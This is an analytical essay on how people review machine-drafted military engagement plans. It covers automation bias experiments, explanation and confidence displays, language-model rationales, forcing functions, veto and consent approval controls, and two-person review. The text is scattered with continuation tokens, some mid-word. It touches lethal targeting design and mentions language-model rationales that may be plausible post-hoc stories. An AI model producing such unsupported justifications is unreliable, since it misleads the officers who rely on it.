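The convoy participants gave the lowest usability ratings to the display that helped them most. Those who saw a reason without its age rated the system 40.8 out of 56, compared with 46.8 for the group without reasons and 45.8 for the group that also saw the age. Their trust scores were also the lowest. If a headquarters lets officers choose their favourite display after a trial, it could easily end up with the one that makes them miss the most errors.

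### Better displays and fewer checks

Psychologists in Australia have continued this work with a task in which software recommends the best unmanned vehicle for a mission and people accept or reject the advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, added a calculator that participants could use to verify the advice, with a small penalty for each use. They also increased the penalty for mistakes on some missions.

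Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate. When mistakes had more serious consequences, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload.

Using the calculator less is not necessarily complacent. If the display already contains what the calculator would show, reading it is also a check and takes less effort. The equal accuracy is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with people gaining something from the display and losing as much by verifying less. In a headquarters, the second possibility would be dangerous, because an officer might stop calling the weapons staff once the screen shows a plausible explanation of why the weapon suits the target.

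A later experiment with a similar task had a better result. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that people with the more transparent display were more accurate, faster and less burdened. They also note that transparency can make people more willing to agree with advice in general. There is therefore fairly good evidence that giving reasons helps in these vehicle tasks, though not always. Most of that evidence comes from laboratory volunteers who knew that the advice might be wrong.

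### When an explanation lowers the cost of checking

Outside the military, explanations have often failed to help people judge an AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as deciding whether a product review was positive and answering law-school admission test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

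Romeo and Conti similarly conclude, in a review of 35 studies from fields such as health care, law and public administration, that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Technical or misleading explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that lead people to verify the advice.

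These results may differ from those of the vehicle experiments because of what the explanations let people check. People could compare the convoy's fog report with a single message, but to judge an explanation of why an exam answer is right, they have to work through much of the question again. If they don't, they can judge only whether the explanation sounds sensible, which it can even when the answer is wrong.

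Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 people, also outside the military, a simulated AI helped participants find the way out of a maze. Whether people relied too much on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much they could earn. A line drawn through a large maze is a useful explanation because checking whether the line crosses a wall is much faster than finding the route.

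The earlier rule for when to check, which compares a check's expected benefit with the effort it takes, shows how an explanation can help a reviewer and how it can do harm. In the example with one wrong plan in 100, the benefit was 0.7 and the effort 1, so the reviewer should skip the check. An explanation that points to the decisive evidence might cut the effort to 0.5, which would make the check worthwhile.

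But the same explanation might also convince the reviewer that the chance of an error is only one in 200. The apparent benefit of checking then falls to 0.35 and the reviewer skips the check, although the plan is as likely to be wrong as before. An explanation therefore has to reduce the effort of checking by more than it reduces the reviewer's suspicion, and text that offers nothing to check can only reduce suspicion.

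### From a goal to a projected outcome

Composing an engagement plan, like solving a maze, takes far more work than checking a particular fact on which the result depends. For example, the earlier plan sends weapon A to target 2 and weapon B to target 1. B's data link has degraded, but the software has no record of this, and the reverse pairing is now better.

Stating the goal would not reveal this fault, because "Minimise the expected surviving value of the targets" describes the plan equally well whether or not the link works. A stated goal could still expose a different mistake, such as a plan designed to destroy a radar that the commander wants left intact. None of the vehicle experiments isolated the effect of stating a goal, so there is little evidence on how often people would notice such a mismatch.

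A list of reasons is more useful if it includes the figures that decide the pairing. An officer who knows about the link can object to the entry "B has a 70% chance of destroying target 1", but has nothing specific to object to in "B is well suited to target 1", though that may be easier to read. Wood and Rebera stress that opacity depends partly on the user, so reasons that are clear to the engineer who wrote them can be meaningless to the officer.

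Source data helps officers who have not heard about the fault. If the display shows that the software's last report on B's link is nine hours old, the reviewer can ask for a new one. In a second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues gave all participants information about hazards on both the current and proposed routes. Giving reasons for the advice then had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice. People who can see the relevant facts about both options may need less explanation.

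In the convoy experiment, adding the age of the report raised acceptance of wrong advice from 19% to 44%. Wright and colleagues believe that the extra information created ambiguity. A participant who reads that a fog report is four hours old does not know whether the fog has cleared, and may give up and follow the suggestion. This result does not mean that displays should hide dates, since the age of the intelligence was the crucial fact about the school at Minab. A date is more useful with a standard to compare it against, such as a rule that nobody may approve a strike on a building from images more than 30 days old. The experiment did not test a rule like that.

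A comparison with the runner-up shows the reviewer an alternative, but here the software scores the wrong plan higher, and the gap between the scores might reassure the reviewer. Showing what would change the ranking would be more useful: "The reverse pairing is better if B has lost more than 15% of its effectiveness." The reviewer can then ask the unit one question instead of recalculating the plan.

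The software can find such switching points by repeating the calculation with different inputs. A plan for ten weapons and ten targets has 100 probabilities, so the display would have to pick out the few that are closest to changing the recommendation. It would also miss any factor left out of the formula, such as a clinic near the target. The vehicle experiments did not include such displays, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic and the maze studies.

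Showing projected outcomes and uncertainty has had mixed results. In an earlier route-planning experiment that Bhaskara describes, people who saw the predicted effects of each route on their resources used more fuel than people who saw only the reasoning. In another, predictions improved people's understanding of what a robot was doing, but the advantage was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers et al., 2016) found that showing uncertainty appeared to make the display less usable but improved performance. In Mercado's experiment, showing uncertainty improved the rejection of wrong plans by a further 14 points.

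The results may disagree because these displays presented uncertainty in quite different ways. Semi-opaque blocks on a robot's resource gauge show that a forecast is vague, while the message "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives the operator something to look up. For the degraded link, a range around the score would be of little use, but with a note that B's link status is unconfirmed, the reviewer would know whom to call.

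The note is useful even when the uncertainty does not change the recommendation. Suppose the software assigns a 10% chance that B's link has degraded. The expected score of the recommended plan, where lower is better, rises from 5.4 to 5.75, and that of the reverse pairing rises from 6.2 to 6.29. The recommendation would change only if the chance exceeded about 31%, so a display that mentions uncertainty only when it changes the recommendation would not mention the link.

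### Confidence figures

A confidence rating estimates, as a number or a word, how likely the software is to be right about a plan. Its appeal is that a reviewer can read it at a glance and save careful checking for the doubtful plans. This works only if the rating varies from plan to plan, because an overall accuracy rate, such as 90%, doesn't help the reviewer decide which plans to check.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter had thirty instructor pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions with an aid that diagnosed where ice was forming and recommended a response. The wrong response to icing can make an aircraft stall. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

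Pilots with the updated display stalled less often, were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and judged the aid's accuracy better. Fewer stalls are stronger evidence than a questionnaire about trust, and the participants were experienced professionals. They had to act quickly on advice they could not easily verify, as strike reviewers often must, although their task was flying rather than reviewing strikes.

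The vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues was less encouraging. Some participants saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. When the software was less confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, took longer and found the work harder. Overall, they were no more accurate than participants without the confidence information.

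The confidence figure had made people more willing to agree in some cases and less willing in others, without helping them see what was wrong. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer might accept 90% of right plans and 40% of wrong ones when the software is highly confident, and 75% and 25% when it is not. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong plans is 50 points in both cases. Accepting fewer plans when confidence is low is sensible if low confidence does mean more errors, but refusing more sound plans can cancel the benefit.

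The two experiments are compatible. The pilots had little else to indicate whether a particular diagnosis was right, so the confidence display gave them new information. Participants in the vehicle task could compare the advice with the details of the mission, and the word "somewhat" may have added little. A confidence figure is probably most useful when the reviewer cannot examine the evidence directly.

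A bad figure also does the most damage there, because software can assign high confidence to a label based on outdated data. The West Point cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as well tested, although its advice was no better. Officers will probably respond to confidence figures in a similar way, so it is important to test the figures against outcomes. If the software reports 95% confidence for 1,000 identifications, about 950 should be right, and the headquarters should run this comparison separately for haze, night and old images.

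### Written rationales from language models

A language model can write a paragraph explaining why a plan is the best choice. This is the newest format and the easiest to add, because the model can write about almost any recommendation. That flexibility also makes its explanations hard to rely on. If an optimiser chose the pairing and a language model wrote the justification afterwards, the text may be a plausible story instead of a record of how the optimiser made the choice, and the model could probably justify the opposite pairing too.

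*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-military experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied on the model's answer more when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

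The result for sources fits the pattern in the convoy experiment, because a person can compare a source with the claim. The result for contradictions is a problem for developers, because contradictions warn readers of possible errors, and a more capable model will probably write more consistent explanations even when its answer is wrong. Polishing the explanations could therefore remove one of the few signs of an error.

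No published experiment appears to have given military reviewers engagement plans with language-model rationales and counted how many of the wrong plans they caught. In the closest studies, people with less at stake and less relevant expertise answered factual questions or solved puzzles with a chatbot. An officer who knows the weapons well might spot flaws in a rationale that would convince a member of the public, but at the end of a shift might also welcome a paragraph ready to paste into the record of the decision.

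If a headquarters uses these rationales, each factual claim should link to the item that supports it and show that item's date, and unsupported claims should stand out. For the Chinese ship, the claim that the cargo contained components for nuclear weapons would have linked to the manifest line the chatbot drew it from, and an officer could have compared the two in about a minute. A general reference to "multiple intelligence sources" would have taken hours to verify and would have looked more authoritative.

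## What the screen recommends and how approval is given

Even a well-sourced explanation may come too late to influence a reviewer who has already seen one plan at the top of the screen with a large approval button beneath it. Designers also decide how much the software recommends, whether the reviewer forms a judgment before seeing the recommendation, and what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

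### How far the display goes

A display can show only data, filter the options, rank them or recommend a single action. Each step beyond showing data saves the reviewer work, but it also replaces a decision that the reviewer might have made differently.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two kinds of display in simulated flights. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches involving icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display with information about the icing, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it.

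Accurate information from either the status or the command display helped pilots. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. A pilot can simply carry out a wrong command, but one who reads a wrong description still has to choose a response, and may notice that the description does not match how the aircraft is flying. Wrong information on the status display still did harm, so leaving the decision to a person only partly protects against bad data.

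*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman with a task closer to engagement planning. Participants looked at a map of enemy units, friendly battalions and artillery, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and assigned a friendly unit to engage it. The software helped in one of four ways, and its advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

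| What the software gave | Gain in accuracy from right advice | Loss of accuracy from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairings with distances and other facts, unranked | Smallest | No such loss |
| All pairings, ranked | Larger | Large |
| The top three pairings | Larger still | Large |
| The best pairing only | Largest | Large |

Correct recommendations made decisions significantly faster, which is the main argument for using them. Wrong recommendations harmed decisions more when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance on software that seldom fails.

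The most useful result for a designer is that people did much worse when the ranking was wrong, even though the full list showed them every pairing, including the right one further down. This fits the decision to leave the Tomahawk display unranked. It also means a headquarters cannot make a recommendation safe by listing the alternatives below it.

The results may overstate the benefit of the unranked list. The list made no recommendation, so its users had no wrong one to follow, and it is unclear whether the facts in it were also wrong in those trials. The icing study is a better guide to what happens when the facts are wrong.

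Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that software can do most of the work of gathering and analysing information, but should have only a moderate role in making decisions unless it is perfectly reliable. This is hard to apply to a plan for ten weapons and ten targets, because nobody can read an unranked list of all ten billion possible plans. A display could instead show two or three plans based on different assumptions, in random order and without scores. These would take longer to read, and reviewers might learn to recognise the plan the software rated highest by other features, such as the amount of detail. The experiment also did not test unranked plans of this kind.

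The display could also recommend less when conditions are poor. It might normally recommend a plan but show only the evidence when haze obscures a vehicle. Parasuraman and colleagues favour adaptive automation, in which the amount of help changes with events or with the operator's state. Their own supporting experiments simulated reconnaissance with unmanned vehicles. They acknowledge the criticism that such systems can become unpredictable, and a reviewer under pressure may not welcome a screen that works differently from one review to the next.

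### Who judges first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people's habit of accepting advice without much thought. The experiment is fairly old and used a simulated AI, but it measured the benefit clearly. For each question, people recruited online looked at a picture of a meal and chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute that would reduce the carbohydrates. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

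Ordinary displays showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence figure. One forcing design made people answer before they saw the suggestion, then let them revise their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third hid it until they asked for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

| | No AI | Ordinary AI displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
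| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people rejected wrong advice 52% of the time, compared with 36% without it (p = .003). They still did much worse on the questions where the advice was wrong than people who had no AI.

The totals in the top row are almost equal, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that in those cases they found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing. If the same changes applied to 1,000 engagement plans, 30 of them wrong, forcing would stop about five more wrong plans and lose about 49 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does at least about ten times as much harm as losing a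 sound one. The calculation uses rounded averages from a task about food, so it shows only that forcing can have a downside even when overall accuracy does not change.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than waiting. It could easily have missed a modest difference, though, because each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design.

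Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that worked best, though the average ratings differed only slightly. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that was not significant. They rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). People who trusted or liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a display by popularity.

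On one measure, choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. On finding the ingredient alone, both groups improved when the AI was wrong, by 21 percentage points for people who enjoy effort and 17 for people who enjoy it less. A headquarters should not assume that forcing would benefit only the officers who enjoy mental effort.

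More recent experiments used similar arrangements but did not compare them with the alternatives. The West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chatbot themselves, as in the design that hid the suggestion, but they followed most of the wrong advice they saw. A button that reveals the recommendation is probably weak protection, because a reviewer with a long queue will press it immediately.

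Requiring every reviewer to draft a plan by hand before seeing the software's would use up most of the time the software saves. A reviewer could instead answer a smaller question first, such as what kind of vehicle is in the picture. This might take ten seconds, and it targets the most harmful errors. The check will become less effective if reviewers learn that they can enter "can't tell" every time and move on.

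A compulsory wait has a different weakness. Participants in the food experiment saw a message saying that the AI was processing the image, but the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. Officers would soon discover this trick. With four reviewers sharing 180 plans an hour, a 30-second wait would also waste almost half of the 64 seconds each reviewer has per plan, unless they spent it examining the evidence.

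In a third arrangement, the person drafts the plan and the software checks it. The person has to think about the whole problem, and the software can catch slips such as a missile without enough fuel. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it loses most of the speed gained by having software draft the plan. In a faster version, the commander sets conditions, such as no strike on a building without an image from the past week. One program then drafts the plan, and another flags any condition the plan breaks.

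A critic can encourage omission errors, because reviewers may take the lack of an objection as confirmation, as some Central Command staff reportedly did before the strike at Minab. But if a critic objects often and is usually mistaken, reviewers will probably start dismissing its objections unread. Suppose it objects to 80% of wrong plans and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 plans, 30 of them wrong, it would raise 24 justified objections and 97 unjustified ones, so about four in five would be mistaken.

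### What silence means

The approval control determines what happens to a plan that the reviewer has not dealt with.

| Control | If the reviewer does nothing | How it can decay |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The strike does not happen | Approving becomes a reflex |
| Veto with a countdown | The strike happens | Reviewers stop opening plans they expect to pass |
| Batch approval | Nothing happens, but one press approves every item the reviewer has not removed | Batches grow and take in unrelated plans |
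| Required reason | The strike does not happen | Reviewers paste stock phrases |
| Hold button | The countdown continues; after a press, it stops | Reviewers postpone every hard case |
| Equal effort for yes and no | The same as under the control it modifies | Refusing brings extra work away from the screen |

Requiring consent ensures that a person acts, but not that the person checks what the machine proposes. In Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), 30 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either between goals within the instruction or in how the aircraft's automation proposed to carry it out. Pilots often failed to detect the conflict and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure.

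They did particularly badly when the automation misapplied the instruction. The equivalent in a headquarters is a plan that pursues the commander's stated aim in an unsuitable way. A reviewer who compares the plan only with the aim would find nothing wrong. Because consent is required, sound plans can lapse while they wait, which gives a hurried reviewer a reason to approve early.

A veto removes most of that delay. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give a longer account of what appears to be the four-drone experiment described earlier. They report that the veto version had the best results on several performance measures despite its users' mistaken strikes, though too few people used it for this finding to be firm. A navy or air force that compared average scores might therefore buy the version with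 the most catastrophic errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that most of the time drones spent waiting came from operators not realising that the drones needed attention. If a strike goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, the same lapse can let a wrong strike proceed.

A reviewer with a veto also has to decide when a doubt is strong enough to act on. Stopping a strike early leaves time to investigate the doubt, but the evidence may be thin, and waiting for better evidence may use up the countdown. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this dilemma in air traffic control, with controllers, pilots and dispatchers working under the rules of a proposed system that would have left controllers to manage exceptions.

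A simple comparison shows when silence should mean yes. Let q be the chance that an unexamined plan is wrong, G the gain from carrying out a sound plan and L the loss from carrying out a wrong one. A veto is better than consent for the plans nobody reaches only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

If 3% of plans are wrong, L has to be less than about 32 times G. A commander who would not let the software fire alone should not give it a veto control, because the software fires alone on every plan the reviewer doesn't reach. q also has to describe the unexamined plans. If reviewers leave the complicated plans until last, more than 3% of the unexamined ones may be wrong.

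Batch approval works like a veto on each plan, because the reviewer has to remove the plans that should not go ahead. It looks like consent because nothing happens until the reviewer presses a button. It also saves less time than it seems to. If pressing a button takes two seconds, approving 20 plans together saves 38 seconds, and any larger saving comes from not reading the plans.

Approving engagements as a batch makes sense when they all depend on one fact, such as whether 12 objects on a radar belong to the same group of attacking drones, because the reviewer can check that fact once. If the objects do not belong to that group, all 12 engagements are wrong, so the software should allow a batch only when the items share the same evidence, and should show that evidence beside the approval button.

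Requiring a reason has some experimental support. Cummings describes a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. But the benefit may not carry over to officers typing into a field that nobody reads, because they don't expect to defend the decision to anyone. If a sentence takes 15 seconds to type, it uses almost a quarter of a 64-second review, and after a week officers may well write "valid target, identity confirmed" every time.

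A more specific question is harder to answer with a stock phrase. The screen could ask the reviewer to select the image that identifies the vehicle and enter the image's date. Software can check whether the reviewer opened that image, but not whether they understood it. Having a supervisor discuss a few of the answers each day would be closer to the arrangement in the experiment.

A hold button lets a reviewer act on a doubt without refusing the plan. The designer has to decide what happens when the hold runs out. If the strike then goes ahead, the reviewer has only gained more time to veto it. If the plan lapses instead, any plan the reviewer held needs their consent to go ahead. Too many holds would overload reviewers, as happened to the drone operators who kept asking for later attack times. Allowing one short hold per plan would limit this, but some plans that needed a second look would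 be lost.

Finally, refusing a plan should take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one press but refusal takes 40 seconds because it requires a written reason and a menu of codes, an undecided reviewer with 64 seconds per plan has a good reason to approve. The experiments above did not vary the effort of approving and refusing, but how much people relied on the AI in the maze studies depended on the effort and reward involved, so reviewers may well respond to effort too.

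It is easy to make the approve and refuse buttons match, but harder to make the two choices equally easy for the commander, because refusing a plan may leave a target uncovered and require a call to the general's staff. Refusing would be less of a burden if the software immediately prepared a replacement plan. Requiring commanders to explain approvals as fully as refusals would narrow the difference further, but it would slow every approval.

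### When delay costs lives

All of these features except the veto and the batch slow the strike down, and in missile defence the delay may harm the people under attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A 30-second wait and a 15-second explanation would have used most of that time.

The comparison above can justify a veto here. Suppose a symbol on the screen is either a missile that would kill 20 people on average if not intercepted or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. If deaths are the only consideration and the interceptor always hits, firing without an answer from the reviewer is better unless the chance that the symbol is a friendly aircraft exceeds about 91%. That chance can be high when friendly flights far outnumber missiles, as they did in 2003. The right default therefore depends on the traffic as well as the speed of the threat, and it can change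 during a war.

Human consent is also possible in some fast defensive systems. Parasuraman and colleagues cite THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. In their 2007 description, software did much of the work of finding the threat and selecting a response, but a person controlled its execution.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, accepts that autonomy increases speed and helps when communications fail. It argues that AI models are most fragile, and automation bias is strongest, under the same conditions, and calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. The claim about bias is stronger than the experiments support. Time pressure made Olson and Sarter's pilots miss more conflicts, but it did not clearly make Shaw and Nave's participants follow more wrong advice. A legal minimum would also achieve little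 if an officer could meet it by pressing a button within two seconds.

The argument from delay is weak for a planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow. The hard cases are in between, such as a launcher that may move in ten minutes. In those cases, the screen can show the latest time approval would still work, so that the reviewer doesn't hurry more than necessary.

### An illustrative review screen

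These features might fit together as follows for the invented plan against the radar, the launcher and the covered lorry, though nobody has tested this screen. The plan arrives at 14:05, and the reviewer has until 14:12 to decide. It sends a rocket to the radar at 14:16, a glide bomb to the launcher at 14:20 and an armed drone to the lorry at 14:23.

| Step | On the screen | What the reviewer does | If the reviewer does nothing |
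|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The latest picture of each vehicle and its surroundings, with the time but no label | Marks each vehicle as a launcher, a radar, another military vehicle, civilian or "can't tell" | The plan stays hidden and lapses at 14:12 |
| 2 | The plan, with the software's labels beside the reviewer's | Opens the evidence where the labels differ | The difference stays marked and blocks that pairing |
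| 3 | Any objection from the checking software, with its source | Answers the objection or refuses the pairing | That pairing cannot go ahead |
| 4 | "Approve", "refuse" and "hold" for each pairing, in buttons of equal size | Presses one and selects the evidence for the decision | That pairing lapses at 14:12 |

In step 1, the reviewer sees families climbing down from the lorry and marks it as civilian. The plan then appears with the software's label, "ammunition carrier", and the checking software flags that this label comes from a picture taken at 11:40. The reviewer refuses the attack on the lorry and selects the live footage as the reason. The software recalculates, and the other two pairings still work because the drone was not suitable for either target. The reviewer approves them with the same number of presses as the refusal took.

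If the launcher began to raise its missile at 14:07, the reviewer could decide on that pairing separately and return to the others afterwards. A hold would give the reviewer one more minute, but only while the weapon could still arrive in time.

The whole review might take 90 seconds. Four reviewers, each busy 80% of the time, could handle 128 plans an hour, so a headquarters that receives 180 would need six reviewers or would have to reserve this screen for the strikes where a mistake would do the most harm.

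## Review by teams and the spread of responsibility

The review screen described above puts the whole decision in front of one person, but most headquarters spread it over several. The extra reviewers may catch fewer wrong plans than a commander hopes, because each may check less when somebody else is checking too, and the same machine may mislead them all. Whoever reviews last may also treat the earlier approvals as evidence that the plan is sound.

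### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of wrong plans. The share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same plans. Here is the result for 1,000 plans, 30 of them wrong:

| | Each reviewer misses | Wrong plans that get through | Out of 30 |
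|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 30% | 9 |
| Two, independent | 30% | 9% | 2.7 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 30% | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5, both relax | 40% | 28% | 8.4 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 65% of the flawed plans that the first one missed. If each is also a little less careful because the other is there, almost none of the benefit remains. Once each misses more than about 42% of flawed plans, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer alone.

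Reviewers can miss the same faulty plans without influencing each other. Two officers in separate rooms will probably make the same mistake if both see the label "ammunition carrier" based on the same outdated image.

### Reading approvals as evidence

A reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a plan has some reason to check it less. Suppose 3% of plans are wrong, and the first reviewer approves 30% of the wrong ones and 95% of the sound ones. About 1% of the approved plans are wrong. If a check has a 0.7 chance of finding an error and a wrong strike causes a loss of 100 units, the expected benefit of checking falls from 2.1 units for an unreviewed plan to about 0.7 for an approved one. If the delay causes a loss of 1 unit, the second reviewer should approve without checking under the earlier rule for when to check.

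This reasoning works only if the first reviewer actually checked the plans. If the first reviewer approved everything at a glance, 3% of the plans are still wrong, and the approvals look the same as they would after a real check. The mistake can grow as more reviewers are added. If the second reviewer also approves without looking, a third who assumes both approvals were independent checks will estimate the chance of a wrong plan at about 0.3%, when it is at least 1%.

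Rank may add to the effect. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites interview studies of hospital staff who double-check drug doses, which suggest that staff put in less effort, neglect checks under time pressure and tend to defer to authority. A captain who sees that a colonel has approved a plan could well defer too.

### Two-person crews

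An experiment in Skitka's report to NASA compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of simulated flying task as in the 1999 study of individuals. In each pair, the pilot followed the target and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map. The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The computer failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

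On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. If one person misses about 31% of the events, two people monitoring independently would both miss only about 10%. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a drop that large, but it could have failed to detect a smaller one.

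Some crews learned in training that they must verify every instruction, and the computer added the word "Verify" to its instructions for half of the crews. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Crews who learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt report the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), which appears to be the published version of this experiment.

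This is better evidence for teaching people about the bias than the 1999 experiment, which gave students only a general warning. The difference between the two kinds of error is plausible, because a wrong instruction on the screen gives a trained person something to check, while nothing on the screen prompts a search for an event the computer missed.

A parallel study at NASA, apparently the one that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, found that professional pilots in two-person crews made these errors too. Skitka notes that the study had no matching group of solo pilots. It shows that experienced crews are vulnerable, but without that comparison it is weaker evidence that the second pilot made no difference.

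### Checking less in company

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. The crew experiments did not record how much each person checked, so they could not show whether social loafing was the cause.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, directly measured how shared responsibility affects the checking of automation. Their 36 participants had three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant. One was to check an automated system against the raw data by opening two readings. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was making the same checks and that only the team's result would count.

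Out of 144 possible full checks, people working alone made an average of 112 and people with a partner made 85 each (p = .03). Over the 48 minutes, the number of checks rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among people with a partner. Partners together covered 125 trials, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two independent people who checked as often as the solo participants would have covered about 137.

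The automation never failed in this experiment, so the study measured checks rather than errors caught. The study was also so small that it could have missed a modest benefit from the second person. But Cymek and colleagues report that two earlier experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013, also found that people made fewer checks when they thought they had a partner, and that these people had a higher risk of omission errors.

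Scott Sagan, who studied security at nuclear facilities, calculated how team size affects reliability, assuming that each extra person reduced individual reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three were still more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually became less reliable. The calculation is theoretical, and the team size at which another reviewer lowers reliability depends on the assumed loss.

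A later experiment suggests that telling reviewers to expect individual feedback may help. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people working in pairs who expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. People in other pairs, who expected individual feedback after the session, found about as many failures as people working alone, and their combined performance was better than one person's.

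### Inspectors who followed a robot

A machine may do the first check. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the computer could record where they looked and for how long. Some students worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects.

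The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session but left five unmarked in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, missing about 15%, while students who followed the robot found 3.3, missing 34%.

The students who followed the robot and those in the other group both uncovered around 90% of each board image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. They also rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues compare this with the life-support students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

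The evidence for the difference is weaker than the reported p-value of .029 suggests, because that value seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .07. The students also knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more careful than inspectors would be after months of working beside a reliable robot.

The robot still improved the inspection as a whole. Students working alone missed 19 of the 96 defects, or about 20%. The robot missed five, and the students who followed it found an average of 3.3 of those, so together they missed fewer than two, provided the students kept the robot's correct marks. A headquarters could therefore benefit greatly from good software even if human review added much less than people thought.

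### Accountability

The effect of individual feedback suggests that people check more when they expect to answer for their own work. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick mentioned earlier, the benefit came from making students answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, so what people answer for matters. An officer whose superiors ask only how many plans were processed has a reason to work quickly, but not necessarily to decide correctly.

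Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

That second result came from an analysis after the fact, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may both feel accountable and check. The pilots may also have felt responsible before the experimenters told them anything, in which case the instruction made little difference. Officers who approve strikes could be more like the pilots than the students. Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability in work with automation that there is little other research to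 settle the matter.

### Who sees what in a targeting cell

The formula for two reviewers assumes that both are able to find the error. In a targeting cell, they often cannot. Suppose an analyst, a weapons specialist, a lawyer and a commander review the plan that includes the covered lorry. Headquarters differ, but the work might divide like this:

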